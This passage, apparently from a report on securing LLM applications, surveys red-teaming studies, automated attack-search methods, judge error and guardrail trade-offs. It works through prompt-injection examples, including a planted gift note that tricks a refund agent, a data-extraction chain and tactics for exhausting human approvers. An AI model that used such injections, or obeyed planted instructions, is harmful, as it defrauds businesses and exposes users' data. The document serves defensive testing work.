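Microsoft's January 2025 study of over 100 products contains evidence for both sides. It draws on more than 80 red-team operations up to October 2024. Besides the FFmpeg flaw, Bullwinkel and colleagues cite researchers who reconstructed encrypted LLM responses from token lengths. That attack exploited how the service transmitted text, not a weakness in the model, so only a more secure method of transmission could stop it. Bullwinkel and colleagues complain that many discussions of AI security overlook such flaws.

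But their other lessons require a new method. They advise companies to assume that an LLM that reads untrusted input can produce any output, and that it may reveal any private information in that input. They found that LLM judges work well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but are less reliable in fields such as medicine, where the team needed human experts. Their most effective attacks often combined several weaknesses. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions, planted instructions that made the application write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. A code scan or a test of the model alone would probably have missed this sequence.

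The study can't show which kind of flaw is more common or does more damage, because it counts products and operations, not the flaws found in them. Microsoft was also testing its own products, which may have better conventional security than a small retailer's products.

Bullwinkel and colleagues expect layered defences to largely contain prompt injection, as they have buffer overflows, a memory flaw that was common in the early 2000s. David C is less hopeful about this comparison. Defences against buffer overflows can rely on a real difference between instructions and data, which some processors now enforce in hardware. Prompts have no such difference, so layered defences may still make prompt injection rare, but they can only make attacks less likely and less damaging.

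Since then, the best models have become much harder to attack. According to the study, jailbreaking most models took few resources, and that may still be true of many. But in a 2026 benchmark of indirect injections, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0 percent of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2 percent against the best model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 percent against most others. The benchmark reuses attacks from public competitions, so it doesn't measure what an adaptive attacker could do. In one such competition, described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 250,000 attempts produced at least one success against each of 13 leading models.

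Companies have also given agents far more power to act. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on a further year of red teaming and adds seven types of failure, one of which is a poisoned plugin or tool description. Microsoft's testers exploited human approval, a conventional control, more consistently than any other weakness. They wore reviewers down with repeated requests or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In several tests, a message from outside led to serious damage, such as stolen data, with no human involvement after someone had started the agent.

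Microsoft mostly proposes extending established practice. It recommends that companies inventory every component an agent uses, lock each tool description to its approved version and verify agents' identities cryptographically. It also recommends basing approval requests on the actual tool calls, because a deceived agent may describe its actions misleadingly. However, Microsoft warns that testing the model alone will miss several of the new failures, and recommends testing the complete system with multi-step attacks. The security testing profession is moving in the same direction. Professional Security reports that CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security firms, launched a standard in 2026 for firms that test LLM applications, after its members said clients wanted evidence that the firms could do this work.

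## How automated red teaming searches for failures

Automated red teaming runs in a loop. The software picks a forbidden outcome, generates an attempt to cause it, runs the application, judges the result and keeps what it learned for the next attempt. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of the field, describes this loop as the common framework behind automated methods. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes human testers working in a similar way, trying something, looking at the response and adjusting.

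Methods differ mainly in how they generate the next attempt. The simplest methods work through a fixed list, while the most elaborate train an LLM to specialise in attacks. All of them depend on the judge that scores each attempt, because a search guided by wrong scores can use up all its attempts on attacks that don't work.

### Several rounds against the refund agent

Suppose the retailer's testers want to know whether a customer can get a refund on a five-year-old order, which the policy forbids. They set up a test copy of the agent with invented orders. The attacker model receives the goal, a description of the agent, and control over emails and gift notes, which customers can write or edit. After each round, it also receives the agent's reply and a log of its tool calls.

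In the first round, the attacker model writes an email that orders the agent to pay. The agent looks up the order and replies that the return period has ended. The attempt fails, but the log shows that the agent checks the purchase date first.

The attacker model therefore writes a second email, which acknowledges that the order is old but says a manager has approved an exception. The agent replies that it cannot confirm the approval. In the third round, the attacker model moves the claim into the order's gift note and words it like an entry by the shop's staff. It then sends a short, ordinary email asking about the refund. The agent reads the note as part of the order record, asks the customer to confirm, and issues the refund. The judge, a small program in this example, finds a new refund on an order too old to qualify and records a failure.

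The testers repeat the attack 20 times to estimate its success rate. Suppose it succeeds 7 times. They then remove one element at a time and find that the attack still works without the manager's name but fails without the staff-style wording. The agent evidently treats anything in the order record as the shop's own words, so the developers know what to fix. The testers save the case to rerun on later versions.

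A real attacker could not see the log of tool calls. Giving it to the attacker model still makes sense, because the retailer wants to find the weakness before an attacker does. But the number of rounds is then a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need.

### Fixed probe libraries

The simplest method sends stored prompts to the application and needs no attacker model. The open-source tool garak contains "probes", which try to cause particular kinds of bad output, and "detectors", which look for that output in the response. The detectors used in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) search for patterns in the text. They identify those patterns accurately but can miss a failure that takes another form. PyRIT, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, can also send stored prompts, and has components for the more adaptive methods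 below.

A probe library needs only access to the application. The result of one probe doesn't affect the next, so the number of runs is easy to predict. A thousand probes repeated 10 times take 10,000 runs. Because the list stays the same, the retailer can also compare this month's agent with last month's.

But a general library is unlikely to include a probe for gift notes or any attack that depends on the retailer's refund rules. Developers may also have trained their models on well-known public probes, which makes a test that finds no failures less informative.

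### Rewriting and branching

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) adds an attacker model that receives a goal, its earlier attempts, the responses to them and the judge's scores, then writes a new attempt. The three rounds against the refund agent work this way. Patrick Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR in 2023 and reported jailbreaks within about twenty queries, though against models that are now old. The tester needs no access to the target model's weights, and the cost per goal is low.

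PAIR's weakness is that it can keep refining a strategy that doesn't work. Dingeto and Leeney describe this problem in their own attacker. When an agent consistently refused to use any tool that changes data, the attacker kept rewording the same attack instead of trying a new strategy.

In TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, the attacker model writes several versions of each promising attempt, and the judge's scores determine which ones it develops further. If it writes four versions of each attempt and keeps the ten best after every round, ten rounds take 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 runs. Without pruning, the tenth round alone would take 4^10 runs, or about a million. A paper by He and colleagues confirms that TAP can need hundreds of runs per task, plus the calls to the attacker model and the judge.

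Pruning saves money but can discard an attack that starts slowly. For example, an attacker might first get the agent to store a harmless-looking false note about a customer, then exploit the note in a later conversation. If the judge scores only visible progress toward a refund, it gives this first step a low score and TAP drops it.

### Keeping a varied collection

A search that rewards only success tends to return many versions of one attack. MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm, avoids this by sorting attempts into a grid and keeping the best one in each cell. The retailer's grid could have one cell for each of its 60 combinations of route and forbidden outcome.

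At each step, the algorithm picks an attack from the grid, has an LLM alter it, and runs the new version. If the new version scores higher than the attack already in its cell, it replaces that attack. Because attacks compete only within their own cell, a mediocre attack through a courier's delivery note stays in the grid even if attacks through emails work much better, and a later change may turn it into a strong one.

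Rainbow Teaming applies this idea to LLMs, with a grid of risk categories and attack styles. He et al. use a similar search against agents and find that it, too, can take hundreds of runs per task. The tester also has to supply the categories, so the search can miss attacks that fall outside them. For example, if nobody at the retailer lists product photos as an attack route, the grid has no cell for them.

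In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) build variety into the goal of the search. Their method looks for a limited set of prompts with the highest total vulnerability score, weighted by the importance of each type of failure. The set must also reach a minimum level of diversity and cause failures in a minimum share of the categories. Many versions of one jailbreak could score well on the total but would fail the other two requirements. In their experiments, the diversity requirement kept the search from reusing the same templates, and the coverage requirement kept it from missing whole categories of failure.

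### Training an attacker

PAIR, TAP and MAP-Elites leave the attacker model itself unchanged, so each new goal starts almost from scratch. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker model's weights, so that it becomes more likely to write attacks like those that worked. A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The attacker model writes a group of attacks for the same goal, and each attack earns a reward r, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The program then calculates the attack's group-relative advantage:

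A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards in the group. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attacks succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one of the eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect on training.

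If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the attacker model learns nothing from the group. This is a serious problem when the application is well defended, because almost all early attempts fail. TrajRed, Zhu and Yang's method for training an attacker, addresses this by measuring how far the agent gets along a known harmful path. For the five-year-old order, the path might be to look up the order, accept the exception, ask for confirmation and pay. An attack that gets the agent to ask for confirmation then scores higher than one the agent ignores.

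In simulated tasks on the workplace chat service Slack, TrajRed succeeded 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 58.3 percent for the best other automatic method Zhu and Yang tested. However, the testers must know a harmful path in advance, so an attack that reaches the goal another way may score too low.

Training an attacker model requires a set of practice tasks, many runs of the application and enough computing power to update the model. Once trained, it can generate attacks for new tasks with little computation. He et al. consider a trained attacker the practical choice when a developer needs thousands of attacks, because TAP and evolutionary search need a new search for each task. The main weakness is that once the attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse the trick in different words. This repetition also makes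 the attacks less useful for retraining the application.

Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA tested whether a trained attacker model can pursue goals it was not trained on. The tester describes a goal in plain language, and a large LLM turns this into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a scoring guide for the judge. GRPO then trains a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to write the attacks. The reward is 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output that contains no usable attack.

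Training raised the attacker's success rate from 33.89 to 85 percent on the kinds of goals it had practised, but only from 20.87 to 29.35 percent on new goals. The two gains are not directly comparable, because an LLM judge scored attacks on the practised goals and garak's detectors scored attacks on the new ones. For some new goals, the automatically written prompts had also drifted so far from the original goal that no attack could satisfy the detector. Still, much of what the attacker learned probably applies only to the kinds of goals it practised.

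Choosing the best version of a trained attacker is also difficult. Another version reached 37.8 percent on the new goals, although it had not done best in validation. On some new goals, success peaked early and then fell as training continued. Successful attacks were also slightly less varied on average after training than before it. An extra reward for variety helped in some training runs but made others collapse. A retailer could start with such a ready-made attacker but would still need to check that the attacks suit its own refund rules.

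### What later attempts add

Two recent benchmarks measured how much an attacker gains from trying again. AgentRedBench, by Dingeto and Leeney, tests agents on simulated versions of 24 business software products, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. An attacker model receives the scenario, the type of attack and a description of the product's tools, and writes the text to plant. The agent then works on an ordinary user's request, and a judge reads the record of its actions. If the attack fails, the attacker model receives the judge's feedback and tries again. Claude Haiku 4.5 served as both attacker and judge.

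About 65 percent of the successful attacks worked on the first attempt. In a separate comparison with a sample of 96, retries raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points, and letting the attacker model adapt raised it by another 8.3. The confidence interval for the 8.3-point gain runs from −4 to +21 points, so adapting may have made no difference.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) found almost the opposite pattern in *Adaptive Adversaries*. They work at Lambda, a cloud-computing company, and presented their benchmark at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Its 21 scenarios include an assistant that drafts replies to support tickets, one that reviews expense claims, and a coding assistant whose input contains a previous user's password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all older models by now, each attacked itself and the other two. Each pair of attacker and defender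 had five contests per scenario, for a total of 945.

Each contest lasted up to 15 rounds and stopped at the attacker's first success. The attacker remembered its earlier attempts, the responses and the scoring feedback, while the defender started each round with no memory of the previous ones. The retailer's agent would be in a similar position if a fraudster opened a new chat after every refusal.

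| Attack success rate | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios, first round only | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| All scenarios, within 15 rounds | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |
| Revealing the previous user's password, follow-up test | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Accepting a research paper on forged authority, follow-up test | 0% | 1.7% | 43.3% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost nothing. The rise seems to come from learning, not just from more attempts. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the responses succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without this history never succeeded, though they also had 15 attempts.

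The two benchmarks probably disagree partly because of how the researchers chose their scenarios. Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidates and kept those in which an attack on Haiku had at least partly succeeded. Jain and colleagues revised theirs so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. Neither result shows how quickly a typical application would fail, but Jain and colleagues' result is a good reason not to assume an application is safe just because no attack succeeds in the first round.

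An average can mislead. In the follow-up tests in the table, with 60 contests per model, Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate but was by far the most likely to reveal the password. The password row would matter to a company choosing a model for a coding assistant, and the last row to one building an agent that reads claims of authority.

A warning in the prompt can fix one weakness without reducing another. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defenders to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. In the paper-review scenario, successful attacks based on forged authority fell from 13 of 45 to none, but the password leaked in 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph.

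A retailer that tests with only one attacker model may miss weaknesses that another would find. The best single attacker found 15, 16 and 24 distinct successful inputs against the three defenders, while all three attackers together found 25, 30 and 53. Some of this gain comes from running three times as many contests.

Saved attacks are much less useful after the model changes. Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of inputs without letting the attacker adapt. The sequences worked again in 67 percent of trials against the same model but in only 12 percent against a different one. If the retailer switches models and its old attacks stop working, it has learned little about the new model and needs to run a new search.

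### When the judge is wrong

Every one of these success rates depends on a judge, and two numbers describe how reliable a judge is. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity, c, is the share of clean runs that it passes. If q is the observed rate, rearranging the earlier formula for a judge's reported rate gives the true failure rate, θ:

θ = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

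*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this correction from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The correction works only if s + c is greater than 1, meaning the judge does better than guessing.

Suppose a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 97 percent specificity flags 5 percent of the retailer's test runs as failures. The true failure rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or about 2.3 percent. In 1,000 runs, about 23 would be real failures, and the judge would flag about 21 of them. It would also flag about 29 of the 977 clean runs, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

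When failures are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If specificity were 99 percent instead of 97, the same 5 percent would imply a true rate of 4.5 percent, and at 95 percent it would imply no failures. The retailer therefore has to measure specificity precisely by having people label a sample of runs. By Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula, 200 labelled clean runs would leave a margin of about 2.7 percentage points on either side of the 2.3 percent, even with unlimited tests. It may be easier to have a person read all 50 flagged runs and remove the false alarms.

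The correction also assumes that the judge is equally reliable on the labelled sample and in the test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that this assumption often fails. The researchers collected responses from four open models under five kinds of attack and kept the 6,642 that an LLM judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers agreed that 1,437 of them (22 percent) were harmful. On a balanced selection of the flagged responses, four other judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on average, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic.

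Those judges would do better in an ordinary test, because the selection left out every response that the first judge did not flag, including the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. But the flagged responses are the ones a red team counts as successes, so the finding still matters for reported attack success rates.

False alarms are especially likely to inflate the measured success of attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless responses, there is a 95 percent chance that it will flag at least one in a set of 100. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a method that generates many responses and picks the most harmful appeared to be the most effective attack, but it was the least effective after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

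Unusual attacks can also cause false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that strings of nonsense characters may lead a model to make up an answer, which common judges then mistake for a successful jailbreak. The attack would seem more effective than it is because it confuses both the model and the judge.

A second judge is only a partial safeguard. Dingeto and Leeney had GPT-5.4 check 178 of Haiku's verdicts, and the two models agreed on 92.1 percent. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 found harm where Haiku had not, which suggests that Haiku was not overcounting its own successes as an attacker. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found topics on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The retailer still needs some human labels because judges can agree by making the same mistake.

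### Checking what the application did

The retailer can avoid many of these errors by checking actions instead of text. To find out whether an attack produced a refund, a program can compare the test shop's refund records before and after the run, much as the judge in *τ-bench* checks the final database. The program should also read the log of tool calls, because the agent may have attempted a forbidden refund that the refund function blocked. A blocked attempt does no damage, but it shows that the attack misled the LLM.

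A good check also tests whether the agent completes the user's legitimate request. AgentRedBench's combined score counts a run as good only if the attack failed and the agent completed the user's task.

Even checks written in code involve choices that can change the result. Jain and colleagues mostly looked for forbidden content in particular fields of the output and counted 108 successes in 945 contests. When they searched the whole output for the same content, the count rose to 152. Opus 4.6 then had 48 failures and GPT-5.4 had 34, which reversed their order. Some of the additional cases were real leaks, but in others the defender only repeated text the attacker had supplied.

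In another scenario, the attacker had to get a code reviewer to approve a dangerous program. The check counted any approval as a success, including some where the attacker had submitted a repaired version. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues reports success rates of 8.3 to 19.0 percent within 15 rounds, while the other version of the paper reports 7.9 to 16.8 percent. Both versions describe 945 contests, so a change in scoring probably explains the difference.

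A trained attacker may exploit gaps in a check. When Padmakumar and colleagues first trained an attacker on one goal with a garak detector as the judge, it more often found simple ways to trigger the detector without a real attack. This was rare when they used varied goals and scoring guides. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure none exploited the scoring. The retailer could do the same for each new type of success before asking its developers for a fix.

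The retailer needs an LLM judge to catch failures that a database check can't detect, such as the agent giving dangerous advice about a recalled kettle. The judge needs the company's policy and the correct facts about the recall, and the retailer needs people to regularly read a sample of its verdicts.

### Human and automated testers

The clearest advantage of automated testing is volume. Covering the retailer's 60 combinations takes 18,000 runs, which would take a person 600 hours at two minutes per run. If each automated run costs 5 cents, software could do the same work for $900 and do many runs at once.

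Some automated methods, however, take a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues give the example of GCG, which uses the target model's internal calculations to find a string of characters that triggers a jailbreak. It takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of 20 tokens. It also needs access to the model's weights, which a company that rents a model does not have.

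*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared manual and automated attacks on Crucible, a practice platform run by the researchers' company, Dreadnode. The study covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked only by hand. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. But when people succeeded by hand, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes with automation.

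These figures don't show how much automation itself helps, because the users chose their own methods. Someone who can write an attack program is probably more skilled than the average user. People also have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes, which makes manual work look faster.

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people find promising ideas and use software to explore variations on them. Their data don't clearly support this, since users who combined manual and automated work solved 63.1 percent of their challenges, while those who only automated solved 76.9 percent. The difference may be because users combined the two mainly on the challenges they found hardest.

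Wei and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by giving each method the same number of queries to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Their evolutionary search found 47 confirmed weaknesses, an older automated method found 23, and human experts found 12. Because no method could gain an advantage by sending more queries, this is better evidence that automated search can find more weaknesses than human experts. However, it is a single test on one fairly small model, run by the researchers who built the winning method.

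The evidence on novelty is more mixed. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* notes that experts devise creative attacks, but crowds of paid testers often reuse templates, which adds little coverage. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that people often miss effective attacks that do not look like natural language. It also cites a study in which the most capable LLM attackers matched experienced human testers.

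In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that expert humans routinely outperform existing automated attacks. In a competition they ran with more than 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none. This shows the weakness of fixed attacks more than that of adaptive software, because the researchers' own automated search also broke most of the defences they tried it on. Automated attackers have improved since then, as Gray Swan's results against Claude Opus 5 show.

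Jain and colleagues note that an attacker model may refuse to write some attacks because its developer trained it to avoid harm, so the search never tries them. Human attackers don't have this limitation. Padmakumar and colleagues turned a safety-trained model into an effective attacker, which suggests that further training can prevent many of these refusals. A retailer that uses an ordinary commercial model as its attacker should still count the model's refusals, because a refused attack can otherwise look like one that the refund agent resisted.

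## How guardrails work, and what they miss

Guardrails stop many common attacks at little cost, but they miss others and sometimes block legitimate work. How well they work depends on which text they check, how strictly the company sets them, and what the application does with the text they flag. Most don't require changing the main model's weights, so even a company that rents its LLM can add them.

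### One refund request, four checks

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle types her request into the support chat. Before her message reaches the LLM, an input check scans it for jailbreaks, direct injections and topics the shop doesn't handle, then either passes it on or blocks it with a stock reply. The check may block an honest customer who writes "please ignore my previous email", because attackers use similar words. It can't detect a planted email, because it scans only the chat.

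The agent then fetches her order record, her earlier emails and a passage from the policy manual. Another check can scan each of these texts before the LLM reads it. If the check finds a hidden instruction, the application can discard the whole text, remove only the suspicious part, or stop and ask an employee. Agents with such detectors usually discard the flagged text or stop for a human, according to Liu (2026) in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes using an LLM to delete the planted instruction and pass on the rest.

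Next, the LLM proposes a tool call, such as a $45 refund to the original card. A check reads the function's name and values, and may also read the customer's request and the LLM's reasoning. It can block a refund on someone else's order or hold a large one until an employee approves it. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes one such check, Meta's AlignmentCheck, which uses a second LLM to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's goal and stops the agent if they diverge. In the paper's example, an AI travel agent reads a poisoned web page and begins to summarise the user's chat history for an attacker, but AlignmentCheck stops it before it sends anything.

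An output check scans the reply before the customer sees it. It can remove another customer's address, block a false claim that a recalled kettle is safe, or add a warning to consult the official notice. It can't prevent a wrongful refund, because the refund has already gone out by the time the check runs.

How often a guardrail raises false alarms also depends on what it checks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard on agents that control robots. Llama Guard raised false alarms on 2.68 percent of harmless tasks when it checked the robot's input, but on 18.39 percent when it checked the robot's plan. A guardrail that works well on the retailer's chat messages may therefore work badly on its agent's proposed actions.

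### Kinds of guardrail

The simplest guardrail is a fixed rule, which is ordinary code that searches for a pattern such as a card number or a link to an unapproved website. It is fast, always gives the same result for the same text, and works best when the forbidden text has a fixed form. It is much weaker against instructions in everyday language, because attackers can rephrase them.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. Llama Guard is an LLM that Meta trained to label messages and replies as safe or unsafe under a list of harm categories. PromptGuard, also from Meta, is a much smaller model that flags explicit attack wording, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. Its larger version has 86 million weights, few enough to run on an ordinary processor. Neither model can determine whether a polite note about a changed refund address is genuine.

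A company can also give an LLM its written policy and ask whether a message or action breaks it. The retailer could then change the policy without retraining anything, and the LLM could take the customer's request into account. However, the LLM's verdict depends on what it is asked. Liu gave two LLMs the user's request and a tool's output, and asked whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. One LLM caught more than 60 percent of the attacks planted in code examples, but only 1 percent of those that changed how the agent answered the user's own question. Liu asked about actions, which may explain part of the gap. An injection can also manipulate the guardrail LLM, because it has to read the hostile text.

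NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets developers write rules, called rails, for a conversation. The retailer could use rails to make the agent look up the official notice whenever someone asks about a recall, and answer only from that notice. Rails can also call a classifier or another LLM. Red Hat includes NeMo Guardrails in one of its products to catch harmful output before it reaches users.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tested the default rails on 200 attacks, many of them disguised. Without the rails, the model caught 50. The rails raised detection of commands in Base64 (an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits) from 13.3 to 100 percent, and of text with look-alike characters from 25 to 95 percent. Much of the gain on encoded text probably came from an instruction in one rail's prompt to look for it. A disguise that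 the prompt doesn't mention might still get through.

Other guardrails use the main model's internal activity. As an LLM processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the text is harmful:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of numbers, w the learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The LLM has already computed x, so running the probe takes almost no extra computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that in one example a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate LLM.

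*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a probe combined with Google's Gemini Flash model made fewer or smaller errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google DeepMind already uses probes to detect people who misuse Gemini for cyberattacks. A retailer that rents its model usually can't add a probe, because probes read the model's internal activity and the retailer has no access to it.

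### Missed attacks and false alarms

Most classifiers give each text a score between 0 and 1, and the application flags every text that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

Reducing a guardrail's false alarms can make it miss most attacks. Liu tested a classifier called PIGuard on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. At its default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard caught about three-quarters of the injections but also flagged 20 percent of the harmless tool outputs. When Liu raised the threshold so that PIGuard flagged only 1 percent of harmless outputs, it caught 2.1 percent of the injections. One harmless output, a confirmation that a password had been updated, scored 1.00.

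A common summary measure, the area under the curve (AUC), can hide this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. In Meta's own test on English text, reported by Chennabasappa and colleagues, the first version of PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.987 and the larger version of PromptGuard 2 had 0.98. Yet at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the first version caught 21.2 percent of attacks and the larger PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5 percent. A few harmless texts with very high scores hardly change the AUC, but they force the company to set a high threshold.

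### One million messages

Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose the retailer receives one million messages, 0.1 percent of them malicious, and its guardrail catches 95 percent of attacks. The guardrail would correctly flag 950 malicious messages and wrongly flag 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91 percent of its alerts would be false.

| | Messages | Flagged | Not flagged |
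|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 | 989,060 |

Of the 10,940 alerts, 950 are real attacks, so the precision, or share of alerts that are real attacks, is about 8.7 percent. The other 9,990 alerts come from honest customers. If an employee spends two minutes on each alert, reviewing them all takes about 365 hours.

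In general, if a share m of messages is malicious, the guardrail catches a share d of them and it wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then:

precision = md / (md + (1 − m)f)

Catching every attack would raise precision only to 9.1 percent, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to 49 percent.

A company can also send flagged messages to a slower, more accurate check instead of blocking them. If that check also catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, about 903 attacks and 100 harmless messages remain flagged. Precision rises to 90 percent, but the two checks together miss about 97 attacks instead of 50. This calculation assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, so precision will be lower if the same odd phrasing triggers both.

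Whether the original guardrail is worth having depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose each false alarm costs the retailer $5 in staff time and lost goodwill, or $49,950 in total. If a successful attack costs $50, the 50 missed attacks add at most $2,500, bringing the total to $52,450. That is slightly more than the $50,000 that all 1,000 attacks would cost with no guardrail. If a successful attack instead exposes customer records and costs $500, the guardrail reduces the total from $500,000 to about $75,000. Both comparisons assume that the LLM would obey every attack that reaches it, so they overstate the guardrail's benefit if the LLM would refuse some attacks.

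The chance of a false alarm also grows with each text an agent reads during a task. If the refund agent reads five texts and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, 4.9 percent of honest requests will trigger at least one.

### Why results vary between tests

Liu compared fifteen classifiers and two LLM judges on three benchmarks: AgentDojo, the retail and airline tasks of *τ-bench* (the source of the mock shop described earlier), and BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code answers with planted instructions. For the retail attacks, Liu put the instructions in product names, which outside sellers write on many shopping sites.

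| Guardrail | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, *τ-bench* | Injections caught, BIPIA | Harmless *τ-bench* tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% | 1.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 67.7% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 20.9% |
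| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 80.3% |

The detection columns use thresholds that give a 1 percent false alarm rate on each benchmark. The last column uses each guardrail's default threshold and counts a task as blocked if the guardrail flags any text in it. At that setting, ProtectAI v2 would block four in five honest customers, making it impractical for a shop.

A company that chose a guardrail by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard, which has one of the worst scores on AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA texts in PIGuard's training data. The data also included 53 of the 62 instructions in the retail test, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1 percent of the outputs containing instructions it had trained on and 55.8 percent of the outputs containing other instructions. The form of the surrounding text seems to matter more than whether the classifier was trained on the attack.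 Horizon-Labs probably did best on the agent tasks because its developer trained it on similar tool outputs.

False-alarm rates were more consistent. A guardrail that often flagged harmless text on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too, though its false-alarm rate on ordinary emails and web pages poorly predicted its rate on either benchmark. The retailer can easily measure this rate by running a guardrail over its own past order records and emails, after removing any known attacks.

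Very low published false-alarm rates need the same check. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates of 0.1 percent for Llama Guard 4, 0.6 percent for PromptGuard and 2.2 percent for OpenAI's moderation tool on one set of harmless prompts. The Llama Guard 4 rate is far below the 18.39 percent for Llama Guard on robots' plans. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which presents a rival detector, argues that classifiers achieve rates below 1 percent on their developers' own tests because the training and test data are so similar.

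StackOne's guardrail, AgentRedGuard, has shown promising results that need outside testing. Dingeto and Leeney report that it reduced the attack success rate by 75 to 77 percentage points on three models, with no false alarms on real harmless data. They trained it on attacks from their own benchmark, but it also worked on business products they had left out of training. They say these attacks share surface features, such as fake audit labels, that a small classifier can learn. An attacker who avoids those features might succeed much more often.

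### Delay

Small classifiers are usually fast enough for a support chat. The larger version of PromptGuard 2 takes 92.4 milliseconds to check about a page of text on a data-centre graphics processor. The smaller version takes 19.3 milliseconds but catches fewer attacks (88.7 percent in Meta's test). AgentRedGuard takes about 39 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. These figures are hard to compare because speed depends so much on hardware and settings. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), for example, reports a median of 14.3 milliseconds for its classifier in one configuration and 32.75 milliseconds in another.

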